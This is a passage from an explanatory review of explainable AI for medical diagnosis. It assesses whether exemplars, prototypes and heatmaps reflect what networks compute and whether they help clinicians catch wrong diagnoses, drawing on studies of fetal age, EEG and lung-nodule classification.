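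The heatmaps often contained visible clues that the model was relying on irrelevant features. When it relied on age, for example, the heatmap could highlight areas of low bone density, which have little to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

This experiment can't show that exemplars fail, because no one in it saw a case-based explanation. But an exemplar might have helped even less with the age bias than the heatmap, which at least highlighted the bones. The doctor of an 85-year-old would probably have seen the X-ray of another very old patient who did have pneumonia, and the resemblance would have been real. However, Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study of ordinary users in which heatmaps were no more effective than the nearest training images, so there is no general reason to think that cases are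 the weaker aid.

An experiment described by Ud Din and colleagues also found little extra benefit from heatmaps. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs without AI, then with its predictions, then with heatmaps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 to 88.5 per cent, but the last increase was not statistically significant.

### What validation can find

A simple test, measuring accuracy separately for each age group, would have exposed the age bias. Suppose a hospital tries such a model on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are 80 or older, and 60 of those 200 have pneumonia. The model predicts pneumonia for all 200 and is right about 90 per cent of the younger patients. Its overall accuracy is 78 per cent, which might look acceptable, but its accuracy for the older patients is only 30 per cent.

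However, the hospital has to think of dividing the results by age. Age is an obvious choice, but nobody would divide them by hospital tag without already suspecting the tag. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with explanations. External validation is better here because it can expose a cue that nobody has thought of, unless the cue is present at every hospital. A model that relies on one hospital's tag will lose accuracy at a hospital that doesn't use it, and the drop will prompt someone to look for the reason.

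Validation also needs many patients. If a model raises false alarms for 20 per cent of people without the disease in one group and 10 per cent in another, a hospital needs about 200 such people from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Finding that many could take years if a group is small.

Testing the model alone isn't enough either, since doctors don't always follow good advice or reject bad advice. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, note that the US Food and Drug Administration's transparency principles cover how well the human and the AI perform as a team. Most of the 140 studies they reviewed measured short-term performance on a task, and few measured what happened to patients. The validation that Ghassemi and colleagues propose instead of explanations has therefore also mostly not been done.

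### The patient in front of the doctor

The main objection to relying on validation is that it yields an average, so the doctor remains unsure about any one patient. Breaking the results down by age or scanner narrows the group but can't identify which patients in it are exceptions. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend a role for explanations in medicine against critics.

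An exemplar can in principle add something about the individual patient, because a visible mismatch with the patient's scan is a reason for doubt that a confidence score can't supply. The value of a mismatch depends on how often right diagnoses also have one. Suppose a model makes ten wrong diagnoses and 90 right ones, and a mismatch is visible in five of the wrong ones and nine of the right ones. A mismatch then raises the chance of error from 10 per cent to 36 per cent, and its absence lowers it to about 6 per cent. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to ask a colleague for a second reading but a poor reason to reverse the diagnosis, because a doctor who reversed all 14 mismatched diagnoses would correct five errors and make nine new ones.

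Researchers could measure those rates, so the two positions differ less than they seem to. A hospital can validate exemplars much as it validates a model, by checking how often visible mismatches accompany errors. Without this check, a doctor who sees a mismatch can't know how much to doubt the prediction.

The review by Strong and colleagues also offers some support for explanations. Of 53 studies that dealt with explanations or the communication of uncertainty, 38 reported that formats such as heatmaps, similar cases and confidence scores made the AI easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance, so at least seven reported both. These counts include small and weak studies as well as strong ones, but they make it hard to argue that explanations never help.

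### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians are accountable for decisions about individual patients, and many are uneasy about advice they can't question. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried that AI would be wrong while appearing confident. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes usually show in a missed question or a hesitant voice, but that a junior might not dare to challenge a machine that appears confident. An annotated exemplar would give the junior something specific to challenge.

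Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in Australian intensive care. The clinicians valued clear explanations they could act on, especially for complex or unfamiliar cases. Some thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once clinicians have learned from experience that it is useful.

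The researchers also showed the clinicians two explanations that gave different reasons for the same alert. The disagreement didn't trouble them much as long as the alert was accurate. This seems to support Ghassemi and colleagues, since the clinicians cared more about accuracy. But every alert in the exercise was accurate. In practice, clinicians have to decide whether to believe an alert before they know whether it is accurate, and conflicting explanations could matter at that point.

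### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires elements of both approaches. According to Strong and colleagues, high-risk systems need human oversight that allows effective monitoring and intervention, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, remain aware of automation bias and override the system. Under Article 13, systems must be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and must come with instructions that describe their accuracy and limitations. Diagnostic software is generally high-risk if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body.

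These duties do not apply yet. An amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The later date should apply to AI in medical devices.

The Act doesn't prescribe a type of explanation, so a developer could offer annotated exemplars as an aid to interpretation. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* uses "interpretability" to mean how clear a model's inner workings are, but the Act focuses more on whether users can make sense of the output. An exemplar could help with that by showing a doctor that "patient" here means something like stage 3 disease. It could not replace the information about accuracy or the means to override the system. If it made wrong diagnoses more convincing, it would add to the automation bias that clinicians should guard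 against under the Act. A developer who presents exemplars as an oversight measure should therefore be able to show that clinicians override more wrong diagnoses when they see the exemplars.

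## Whether the exemplar shows what the network actually compared

An exemplar can help a doctor check a network's reasoning only if the diagnosis depended on what the exemplar shows. Innani and colleagues distinguish causal validity from causability. An explanation has causal validity if changing the feature it points to would change the network's prediction. It has causability if it gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding of the case. A stage 3 DaT scan with a neurologist's notes could have high causability even if changing the features it points to would not change the prediction.

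### A real scan in place of an average

A cluster centre has no scan of its own, so the doctor sees the nearest real scan instead. In a space with many dimensions, even that scan can be far from the centre. Suppose a cluster contains 10,000 scans whose 128 numbers vary independently around the centre, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A typical scan then lies about 11.3 from the centre (the square root of 128). The closest scan, which serves as the exemplar, lies about 8.7 away, roughly three quarters as far. If a patient's scan also lies 8.7 from the centre, but in an unrelated direction, it is about 12.3 from the exemplar, so the two scans may have little in common.

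In two dimensions, the closest of 10,000 scans would almost coincide with the centre. Real latent representations fall between these cases because their numbers are correlated. A developer can check where a network falls by comparing each exemplar's distance from its centre with that of a typical cluster member.

The clusters also depend on choices unrelated to the patient. In the earlier example, the six training scans were at 1, 2, 4, 9, 10 and 12. If the three low ones are non-patients and the three high ones are patients, two clusters separate the groups cleanly. With three clusters, two groupings tie for the lowest total squared distance, 5.17, and the random start determines which one the procedure finds.

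| Clusters | Centres | Centre closest to a new patient at 6 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {4}, {9, 10, 12} | 1.5, 4, 10.33 | 4 | Non-patient |
| {1, 2, 4}, {9, 10}, {12} | 2.33, 9.5, 12 | 9.5 | Patient |

The network and the scan are the same in both rows, but the label and the exemplar differ. The usual remedy of running k-means several times and keeping the best result cannot break a tie. Exact ties are unlikely with thousands of scans, but near-ties can cause the same trouble because a small change in the training data may alter which result is best.

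Innani and colleagues warn that a biased dataset or a poor latent space can produce exemplars of common artefacts instead of biologically meaningful features. This can happen because k-means minimises the total squared distance between slides and their nearest centres. If 500 tissue slides have a fold and eight have a rare tumour, giving the folded slides their own centre will usually reduce that total more than giving the tumour slides one. Innani and colleagues recommend collecting exemplars from several institutions, checking whether pathologists agree that each one is relevant, and showing contrasting cases from the other side of a diagnostic boundary.

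### When the nearest centre contradicts the network

A nearest-centre classifier is separate from the network whose latent representations it uses, and the two can disagree. Suppose these representations have two coordinates, with the healthy centre at (0, 0) and the diseased centre at (6, 0), and the network diagnoses disease whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. The network diagnoses disease in a patient's scan at (2.5, 0), but the scan is closer to the healthy centre (2.5 away) than to the diseased one (3.5 away). The nearest-centre boundary is halfway between the centres, at 3, so the two classifiers disagree about every scan with a first coordinate between 2 and 3.

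The network may well be right. Suppose healthy scans have a standard deviation of 0.7 and diseased scans have a standard deviation of 2. The patient is then 3.6 standard deviations from the healthy average but only 1.75 from the diseased one. Distance to the centre ignores this difference in spread, whereas a trained network can learn to place its boundary closer to the tighter group.

When the network detects disease but the nearest centre is healthy, a system that takes its label from the nearest centre, as the Parkinson's system does, would display "healthy" with a healthy exemplar. The doctor would never learn that the network had detected disease. A system that reports the network's diagnosis could display "diseased" with the nearest diseased exemplar, which would hide the fact that the healthy centre is closer. A better display would give the network's diagnosis with a warning that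 the nearest centre has the other label, and show both exemplars with their distances. It would also suggest a second reading, because with only two possible diagnoses, one of the classifiers must be wrong.

A developer can find out how common such conflicts are by measuring the agreement rate, the share of new scans on which the network and the nearest centre give the same diagnosis. Comparing their accuracy is not enough, because two equally accurate methods can make errors on different inputs. In the Parkinson's test, the nearest centre was wrong on 21 of 1,130 inputs and the network on about 22. The two methods agreed almost everywhere if these were the same inputs, but disagreed on about 43 inputs, or nearly 4 per cent, if they were all different. The developer should also calculate the rate separately for borderline patients. For example, 40 disagreements among 1,000 patients give an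 agreement rate of 96 per cent, but if all 40 are among the 100 borderline patients, the rate for that group is 60 per cent.

Cluster purity, the share of a cluster's scans that have its most common label, can reveal the problem if the developer uses the network's diagnoses as the labels. If 100 scans fall in the healthy cluster and eight of them have a first coordinate above 2, the purity is 92 per cent. A developer who used only the doctors' diagnoses could miss the conflict. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, k, and reaches 100 per cent when every scan has its own cluster, so it can't justify the choice of k.

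To test stability, the developer repeats the clustering from many random starts and counts how often each patient keeps the same label and the same exemplar. Comparing whole groupings is less informative because it can hide changes for individual patients. The two groupings in the table agree on 11 of the 15 pairs of scans, but the patient at 6 gets opposite labels. Retraining the network from a new start and clustering again is a harder test, because the latent space changes too.

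Even a system that does well on all three checks may choose its exemplars using features that don't affect the diagnosis. K-means gives every latent coordinate equal weight, unlike the network's final layer. In the example, the network uses only the first coordinate. Suppose the second depends on the type of scanner, and there is another diseased centre at (6, 8) for scans from a different machine. A patient at (6, 5) is 3 from that centre and 5 from the one at (6, 0), so the doctor sees the exemplar from the other machine, even though the second coordinate has no effect on the diagnosis.

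One possible fix is to cluster the scans only by what affects the diagnosis, which is a single direction in the latent space when there are two possible diagnoses and a linear final layer. If the developer projects every latent representation onto that direction before clustering, the exemplars can differ only in how strongly the network favours disease. They might still show the stages that neurologists recognised in the Parkinson's exemplars if more advanced disease also produces a stronger score, but exemplars that differed in other ways would disappear.

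### Alike to the network, different to the eye

Prototype networks avoid the problem of a second classifier because they make the diagnosis by comparing the image with their prototypes. But a doctor who sees that the network has matched two patches will assume it matched them because they look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption on ProtoPNet, using its developers' collection of bird photographs. They argued that the explanations make sense only if patches that the network rates as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa.

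They first tried to make the network match things that look different. They took a correctly classified photograph in which the network had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a bird's head. They altered the image so that the network would match the same prototype to somewhere else, such as the stomach. The method repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the similarity at the new place and lower it at the old one. No colour value could change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too small a change for people to see.

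Hoffmann and colleagues counted an image as a success if they could move any of its five strongest prototypes. With two base networks, they succeeded on 99.5 and 93.0 per cent of 200 images. In the examples they show, the network still classified the species correctly while matching a head to a stomach.

Scans are unlikely to be altered in this way by accident, so the result mainly shows that the latent space allows absurd matches. Their other experiment is closer to hospital conditions. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs, which leaves faint marks that people hardly notice. They then tested the networks on photographs with the same compression and on the originals.

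| Base network | Accuracy, no compression in training or test | Half the species compressed in training and test | Half compressed in training, none in test | Random compression in training, none in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

Compression raised accuracy when it matched the training data, probably because the network could use the compression marks to narrow its choice to half of the species. When the marks disappeared, accuracy fell sharply. Only half the test photographs had changed, so accuracy on the affected species must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. The displayed matches paired one patch of bird with another, which gave a viewer no reason to suspect that compression mattered.

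The COVID-19 images from the cluster-centre experiments could have carried a similar cue. If the separate sources of the positive and negative images compressed them differently, a network could have used the difference, and the exemplar would still have looked like an ordinary lung. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test cluster centres or medical images, but the method they tested also depends on distances in a latent space. They suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound could cause similar failures. They also think such failures matter more in medicine, because flaws in the explanation of a scan are harder to spot than the difference between a stomach and a head.

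Both problems have partial repairs. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed random training images from every species, compression marks no longer predicted the species and accuracy recovered (last column of the table). The similarities became steadier but still changed somewhat with compression. Training the network on deliberately altered images reduced the success rate of the head-on-stomach attack to 34 and 27 per cent, but it also cut ordinary accuracy from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent with one base network and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent with the other. Hospitals are unlikely to accept that loss for a better explanation. The compression repair works only if the developer knows what to vary, so it wouldn't help with a cue that nobody suspects. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

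### Highlighted patches that depend on the rest of the image

The box that ProtoPNet draws around a match may not contain everything that produced the match, though a doctor will naturally assume it does. The network compares patches in a late layer, after many convolutions have mixed information from neighbouring regions, so the numbers for one patch can depend on much of the image. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this by changing only the pixels outside the box, in whatever way most reduced the match inside it. These changes would have no effect if the match depended only on the pixels inside the box.

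They use four measures. One compares the position of the box before and after the change, using

1 − (area common to both boxes) / (total area covered by either)

which is 0 if the box stays put and 1 if it moves somewhere else entirely. Another is the relative fall in the prototype's strongest similarity. In the example they illustrate, it fell by 75 per cent, although the pixels inside the original box had not changed. The other two measures are how many prototypes from other classes overtake the original one, and how much accuracy falls.

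A mammogram network could therefore draw its box exactly around a mass even if part of the similarity came from elsewhere in the image, such as a marker in the corner. Few of GRAPE's strongest matches fell inside the radiologists' boxes, and Sacha and colleagues' results suggest that even a match inside one would not prove the network relied on the lesion.

However, the test looks for the most damaging change, so it shows how much the surroundings can matter rather than how much they usually do. Schlinge and colleagues used a milder test that added random noise outside the highlighted region. They also replaced ProtoPNet's highlighting method with one that traces the similarity score back through the network. Even so, the highlighting missed more of what influenced the matches in ProtoPNet than in PIP-Net, where it was most complete.

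Sacha and colleagues also propose a repair for use during training. The image passes through the network once as usual and once with everything outside the highlighted region hidden. The loss then includes a penalty for the difference between the two similarity maps,

L = ‖s − s′‖

where s is the map for the full image and s′ the map for the masked one. They also cover random rectangles in the training images with grey or noise, to encourage prototypes that depend on small regions. They report that the approach reduced misalignment in several existing prototype networks, but they tested it on birds. In medicine, the surroundings are sometimes legitimate evidence. A network trained to ignore everything outside a small region might lose the comparison between the two sides of a DaT scan.

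### How much evidence the display leaves out

A doctor will look at a few matches at most, so it matters how many others contribute to the diagnosis. In their comparison of prototype networks, Schlinge and colleagues count a prototype as active in an image if its similarity is more than a tenth of the strongest. They include ProtoPool, whose classes share a small set of prototypes. The table gives their averages for the bird photographs.

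| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Active in an average image | Negative weights for every positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% | 2,000 | 1,348 | 0.25 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% | 205 | 168 | 0.54 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% | 858 | 68 | 0 |

The figure of 1,348 overstates the problem, because most active prototypes have no weight in the score of any one species. More than 99 per cent of ProtoPNet's final weights were zero, which leaves about 14 prototypes per species on average. A display of the five best matches would still omit most of these. About three of the 14 would count against the species, and a list of similarities does not show this negative evidence. When ProtoPNet had to recognise many attributes at once in a collection of animal photographs, it had almost as many negative weights as positive ones. PIP-Net avoids this problem because its design does not allow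 negative weights.

Schlinge and colleagues found that the prototypes were often ambiguous. A prototype might represent a recognisable part in one photograph, but it usually corresponded to several different parts across the test set. They could often guess its meaning from a single image, but no longer could once they compared that image with the training image closest to the prototype. PIP-Net performed best overall, partly because it trains on two altered versions of each image and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. Even so, its prototypes often highlighted the background in two of the four image collections.

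Schlinge and colleagues removed about 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes to try to eliminate those that show background. Accuracy fell from 70.2 to 69.1 per cent, which they interpret as a sign that the background had still been contributing. The drop is smaller than the variation between their training runs, so it is weak evidence. They used no medical images. They also trained all three networks under different conditions from the originals and got accuracies roughly 5 to 10 per cent below the published figures, so better training might produce clearer prototypes.

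### Scoring prototypes when the right answer is known

Prototypes are hard to score on real scans because nobody knows exactly which features should determine the diagnosis. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using artificial images that resemble lung nodules. A program sets six features of each nodule and calculates a diagnostic score from 1 to 5 by a fixed rule, so both the correct score and the reasons for it are known.

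HierViT and Proto-Caps, the two networks tested, display a separate prototype for each feature. A radiologist using either network would see one training image as the example of the nodule's roundness and another as the example of its edge. The table shows how often the prototype had the right value in 500 test images, after training on 1,800. A value counts as right if it is within one point on the five-point scale, except for internal structure, which is either present or absent.

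| What the prototype should show | HierViT | Proto-Caps |
|---|---|---|
| Roundness | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| Spikes | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| Edge sharpness | 88.0% | 94.5% |
| Size | 96.0% | 86.3% |
| Brightness | 100% | 99.5% |
| Internal structure | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| Diagnostic score calculated from the prototypes alone | 97.7% | 98.8% |
| Network's own diagnostic score | 99.7% | 100% |

These are the most encouraging results for prototypes in this area, although the scoring is lenient. If the values were evenly spread from 1 to 5, a prototype that always had a value of 3 would be right in 60 per cent of cases. The last two rows are roughly equivalent to the agreement rate for cluster centres. With HierViT, the prototypes led to a wrong score in at least ten images that the network got right, and with Proto-Caps in six. In those cases, the displayed examples can't fully account for the network's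 answer.

Correct prototypes don't guarantee correct reasoning either. In the artificial rule, an oval shape raises the score of a nodule without internal structure and lowers the score of a nodule with it. The networks that Gallée and colleagues tested learned this correctly only for nodules without internal structure. A network could therefore show the right examples of roundness and internal structure but combine them wrongly, and a doctor who checked each pair of images would find nothing wrong.

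Gallée and colleagues caution that results on these images don't transfer directly to real nodules, whose features are less distinct and whose diagnosis follows no simple formula. The images are more useful for ruling methods out, because a network that chooses the wrong prototypes on these simpler images is unlikely to do better on real scans.

### Whether people see the likeness the network measured

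In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied how nearly 1,000 participants responded to visual explanations. They tested two heatmap methods and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The participants weren't clinicians, and the images they saw for the prototype networks were of birds. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

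Kim and colleagues asked participants to judge how well the patches matched for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and the participants' judgements differed from the networks'. They found this gap with ordinary photographs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had to add noise or compression to separate human judgements of similarity from the network's.

The participants also had trouble using explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, they picked the correct one only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Yet they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 per cent more accurate.

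*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues' study was unfair to prototype networks. The first complaint is that it asked participants to rate vague qualities on fine-grained scales, which people use inconsistently. The second is that it separated the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, although many of these networks compare an image with all the prototypes and weigh each match by its score. The second complaint is stronger, because participants who can't see the scores may give a weak match as much attention as a decisive one. But the scores wouldn't make two patches look more alike, and seeing them might lead people to accept a match they would otherwise have doubted. Kim and colleagues had simplified the display after pilot studies, since ProtoPNet's full explanation of one prediction has ten prototypes with heatmaps,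 scores and weights. Busy clinicians would probably need a simpler display too.

Another fix is to state why two patches match. Schlinge and colleagues cite work by Nauta and colleagues that examines why a network scores a prototype and a patch as similar, including how changes to an image's colour and light affect the score. Suppose a patch of a scan has a similarity of 3.0 to its prototype. If the similarity falls to 1.2 when the software reduces the contrast, but only to 2.9 when it smooths the texture, the match depends mostly on contrast. The display could then label the match "similar mainly in contrast", which would correct a radiologist who had assumed that the patches shared a spiky edge. This works only for features that the developer thinks to vary, so the display would not mention compression marks unless the developer had tested for them.

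### What annotations add and what they distort

The note on an annotated exemplar describes what a clinician saw in the scan, but the network may have used something else. Suppose the note on a Parkinson's exemplar reads "reduced signal on the left", while the network grouped the scans by overall brightness. A new patient's scan is dim because the camera collected too little signal, and the network matches it to this exemplar. The doctor reads the note, looks at the left side, finds a slight asymmetry of the kind many healthy people have, and accepts the diagnosis. Without the note, the doctor might have noticed that the whole image was too dark.

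The note can still contain useful facts. If it records that later examinations confirmed the exemplar's diagnosis, that is true whatever the network computed, and the doctor can treat the case as a precedent. The note becomes misleading when the doctor takes it as the network's reason for the new patient's diagnosis. An interface could reduce this risk by putting the clinician's description under a heading such as "findings in this earlier patient", separate from anything offered as the network's reasons.

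Developers can also build the descriptions into training, as Barnett and colleagues did by penalising their mammogram network for matching anything outside the area a radiologist had marked. The networks in *FunnyNodules* go further and learn a labelled prototype for every feature. But a correct label doesn't prove that the network used the right part of the image. When Gallée and colleagues compared HierViT's heatmaps with the regions that define each feature, the heatmaps followed the nodule's general outline and matched those regions only loosely. Innani and colleagues also warn that what a network has learned as "stroma", the connective tissue around a tumour, may drift from what pathologists mean by the word.

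A developer can test an annotation by editing the feature it describes and measuring how the latent representation moves. Suppose an annotation cites reduced signal on the left side of a scan, and the exemplar is at a distance of 2 from its own cluster's centre and 5 from the nearest centre of the other diagnosis. If restoring the signal changes these distances to 4 and 3, the feature helped to determine the cluster. If the distances don't change, it did not, and the annotation should not present it as a reason. Innani and colleagues advise making such edits realistic, for example by blurring a region or filling it with neighbouring tissue, because a black rectangle is an artefact that can change the network's output. A hospital with only five exemplars could test every feature in every annotation before doctors see them.

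## Whether clinicians catch more wrong diagnoses when shown exemplars

An exemplar can match what the network computed and still not help clinicians catch its errors. The cluster-centre papers did not test whether their exemplars do this, so the evidence has to come from related methods. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, gave clinicians a prototype network that estimates the age of a fetus. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, tested one that classifies recordings of brain activity. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, showed radiologists example lung nodules. In a much larger experiment in 2022, 220 physicians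 in the United States read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice.

To isolate the effect of exemplars, an experiment has to compare clinicians who see a prediction and exemplars with clinicians who see only the prediction. It also has to report results separately for right and wrong predictions.

| Experiment | Readers | Cases shown with the prediction | Comparison | Right and wrong predictions separated? |
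|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolson and colleagues | 10 | Matching parts of training images | Prediction alone | Only through measures of reliance |
| Barnett and colleagues | 8 | One similar recording | No AI | No |
| Chest X-ray experiment | 220 | One typical X-ray of the predicted disease | Prediction with a box on the patient's X-ray | Yes |
| Gallée and colleagues | 6 | An example nodule for each feature | Prediction alone, or with feature scores | Yes |

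### Estimating the age of a fetus

Sonographers usually estimate how far along a pregnancy is by taking measurements of the fetus, such as head circumference, and comparing them with a growth chart. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate this by eye from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Each reader assessed 65 images, ranging from 13 to 42 weeks, three times, at least a day apart. They had no help the first time, saw the model's estimate the second time, and saw the same estimate with an explanation the third time.

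The model was a version of ProtoPNet, which sorts images into classes. The team therefore divided the range from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 bands, most of them about two weeks wide, and let each prototype count towards several bands. They also removed the weaker connections, so that four prototypes accounted for 80 per cent of the model's prediction on average, up from 42 per cent. The readers saw heatmaps and boxes that paired regions of the new image with regions of training images. Written instructions and a video told them to read each pair as "this looks like that".

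| Average over the ten readers | No help | Prediction | Prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The predictions clearly helped, reducing the error by 7.8 days (p = 0.008). The prototypes reduced it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be chance (p = 0.6). That test wastes information by treating the stages as if different people took part in each, but comparing each reader with themselves leads to the same conclusion. The ten individual changes listed in the paper give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the prototypes' average effect that runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. A worthwhile benefit is still possible, since 4.5 days is more than half the improvement from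 the predictions.

The model's estimates were off by 9.4 days on average. Readers who copied every estimate would have had a lower average error than this group did in any of the three stages. A fall in average error therefore can't show that prototypes help clinicians recognise the model's mistakes, so the team also measured reliance.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

No estimate of age is exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues did not classify the model's estimates as correct or incorrect. They asked whether the model was closer to the truth than the reader had been without help. Let y be the true age, p₁ the reader's first estimate, p₂ the estimate after seeing the model's output, and m the model's estimate. The reader relied on the model if the second estimate was closer to it than the first:

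|p₂ − m| < |p₁ − m|

Relying on it was justified if the model had the smaller error:

|m − y| < |p₁ − y|

Reliance is appropriate if both statements are true or both are false. If only the first is true, the reader over-relied on the model, and if only the second is true, the reader under-relied on it.

Suppose a reader first estimates 30 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 26, and settles on 28. Whether that was a good decision depends on the true age.

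| | True age 27 weeks | True age 31 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the first estimate | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| Error of the model | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| Did the reader move towards the model? | Yes | Yes |
| Was the model closer to the truth? | Yes | No |
| Result | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Error of the final estimate | 1 week | 3 weeks |

The reader did the same thing in both cases. An older measure, the weight of advice, ignores the truth and records only how far the reader moved:

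(p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − m)

The measure runs from 0, when the reader ignores the advice, to 1, when the reader adopts it completely. Here it is 2/4, or 0.5, in both columns. The average was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with prototypes as well, which was not a significant difference either (p = 0.58).

Appropriate reliance rose by 3.4 points (p = 0.3), or about two images out of 65 for each reader. Because at least a day passed between stages, readers would have changed some estimates even without advice. A reader whose estimates changed at random would move towards the model about half the time and score about 50 per cent, so 65.8 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The measure also treats a one-day shift the same as a four-week shift. If the model was closer to the truth on 80 per cent of the images, a reader who always moved towards it would score 80 per cent, better than the group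 did with prototypes.

With prototypes, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, so readers erred mostly by ignoring the model when its estimate was better than theirs. They may still have been poor at spotting its bad estimates. For auditing, the relevant measure is the share of bad estimates that readers follow. Suppose the model was worse than the reader on 13 of the 65 images and the reader followed it on seven of those. Over-reliance would be only 11 per cent of all images, but the reader would have followed more than half of the bad estimates.

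### Who gained and who lost

Six of the ten readers made smaller errors with the prototypes than with the prediction alone, and four made larger ones. The changes ranged from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse.

Some of these changes had little to do with judging the explanations well. One of the two readers who improved most went from agreeing with the model on 49 per cent of images to 98 per cent after seeing prototypes. This reader said that seeing which parts of the image the model used had increased their trust. Because the model was much more accurate than the readers, trusting it almost every time was enough to reduce their error. Another reader's agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent, and their error grew by 4.4 days. The explanations had made this reader lose interest in the model's predictions, to the point of not revealing them. Two more readers agreed with the model on every image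 in both stages, so the prototypes could hardly have affected them.

Several readers found the matches confusing. One could not understand why some explanations involved fetuses of completely different ages, which probably happened because prototypes could count towards several age bands. Another complained that the heatmaps and boxes often had nothing to do with the test image. The box sometimes covered the back of the skull and sometimes the front, although the head in the test image was in a different position.

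Readers who said after the last stage that the explanations had helped tended to have improved more (r = −0.74 between agreement that the explanations were helpful and the change in error). Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't have picked out these readers in advance. One reader found it interesting to see how the AI reached its estimate, but that reader's error rose by 4.6 days, more than anyone else's.

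The team had expected the explanations to raise readers' trust, but they did not change it significantly. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" from 2.5 to 3.1. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations clashed with how sonographers reason, which is by measurements and landmarks. Other evidence for this idea is weak. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when its reasons overlapped with their own, but the correlation was only 0.087.

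### A fixed order and an unfamiliar task

All the readers went through the stages in the same order, so the effect of the prototypes is mixed up with the effect of practice. By the third stage, they had already estimated the age in every image twice. Practice may account for some of the 1.4 days, so the prototypes may have helped even less than it seems. Boredom could have had the opposite effect. The order of the stages may also have affected the increase in confidence, as Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge. Showing half the readers the prototypes before the plain predictions would have helped to separate these effects.

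A better reason to hope that exemplars will help more elsewhere is that this task was unfamiliar. Nobody learns to judge a fetus's age by eye, and the readers' average error of more than three weeks suggests that they had little basis for deciding whether two skulls looked equally old. A neurologist comparing two DaT scans, by contrast, knows what a normal scan looks like and which differences matter. The experiment also tested only visual similarity without explanation, and annotations might have helped the sonographers. One of them wanted to use the diameter of the cerebellum as a guide, and a note on each training image could have supplied that measurement.

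### A large gain with an unknown cause

Barnett and colleagues report a much larger benefit. Their network classifies electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, from intensive-care patients as showing a seizure, one of four other potentially harmful patterns, or none of these. Its prototypes are closer to exemplars than ProtoPNet's patches are, because each represents a whole 50-second recording from an earlier patient. At least 20 experts had voted on the pattern in each recording that could become a prototype. Of the 45 prototypes, 15 represent cases halfway between two patterns.

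Eight people completed the experiment, among them a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None was an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with AI and once without. With AI, they also saw a similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's predictions. Average accuracy rose from 47 per cent without AI to 71 per cent with it, and all eight improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

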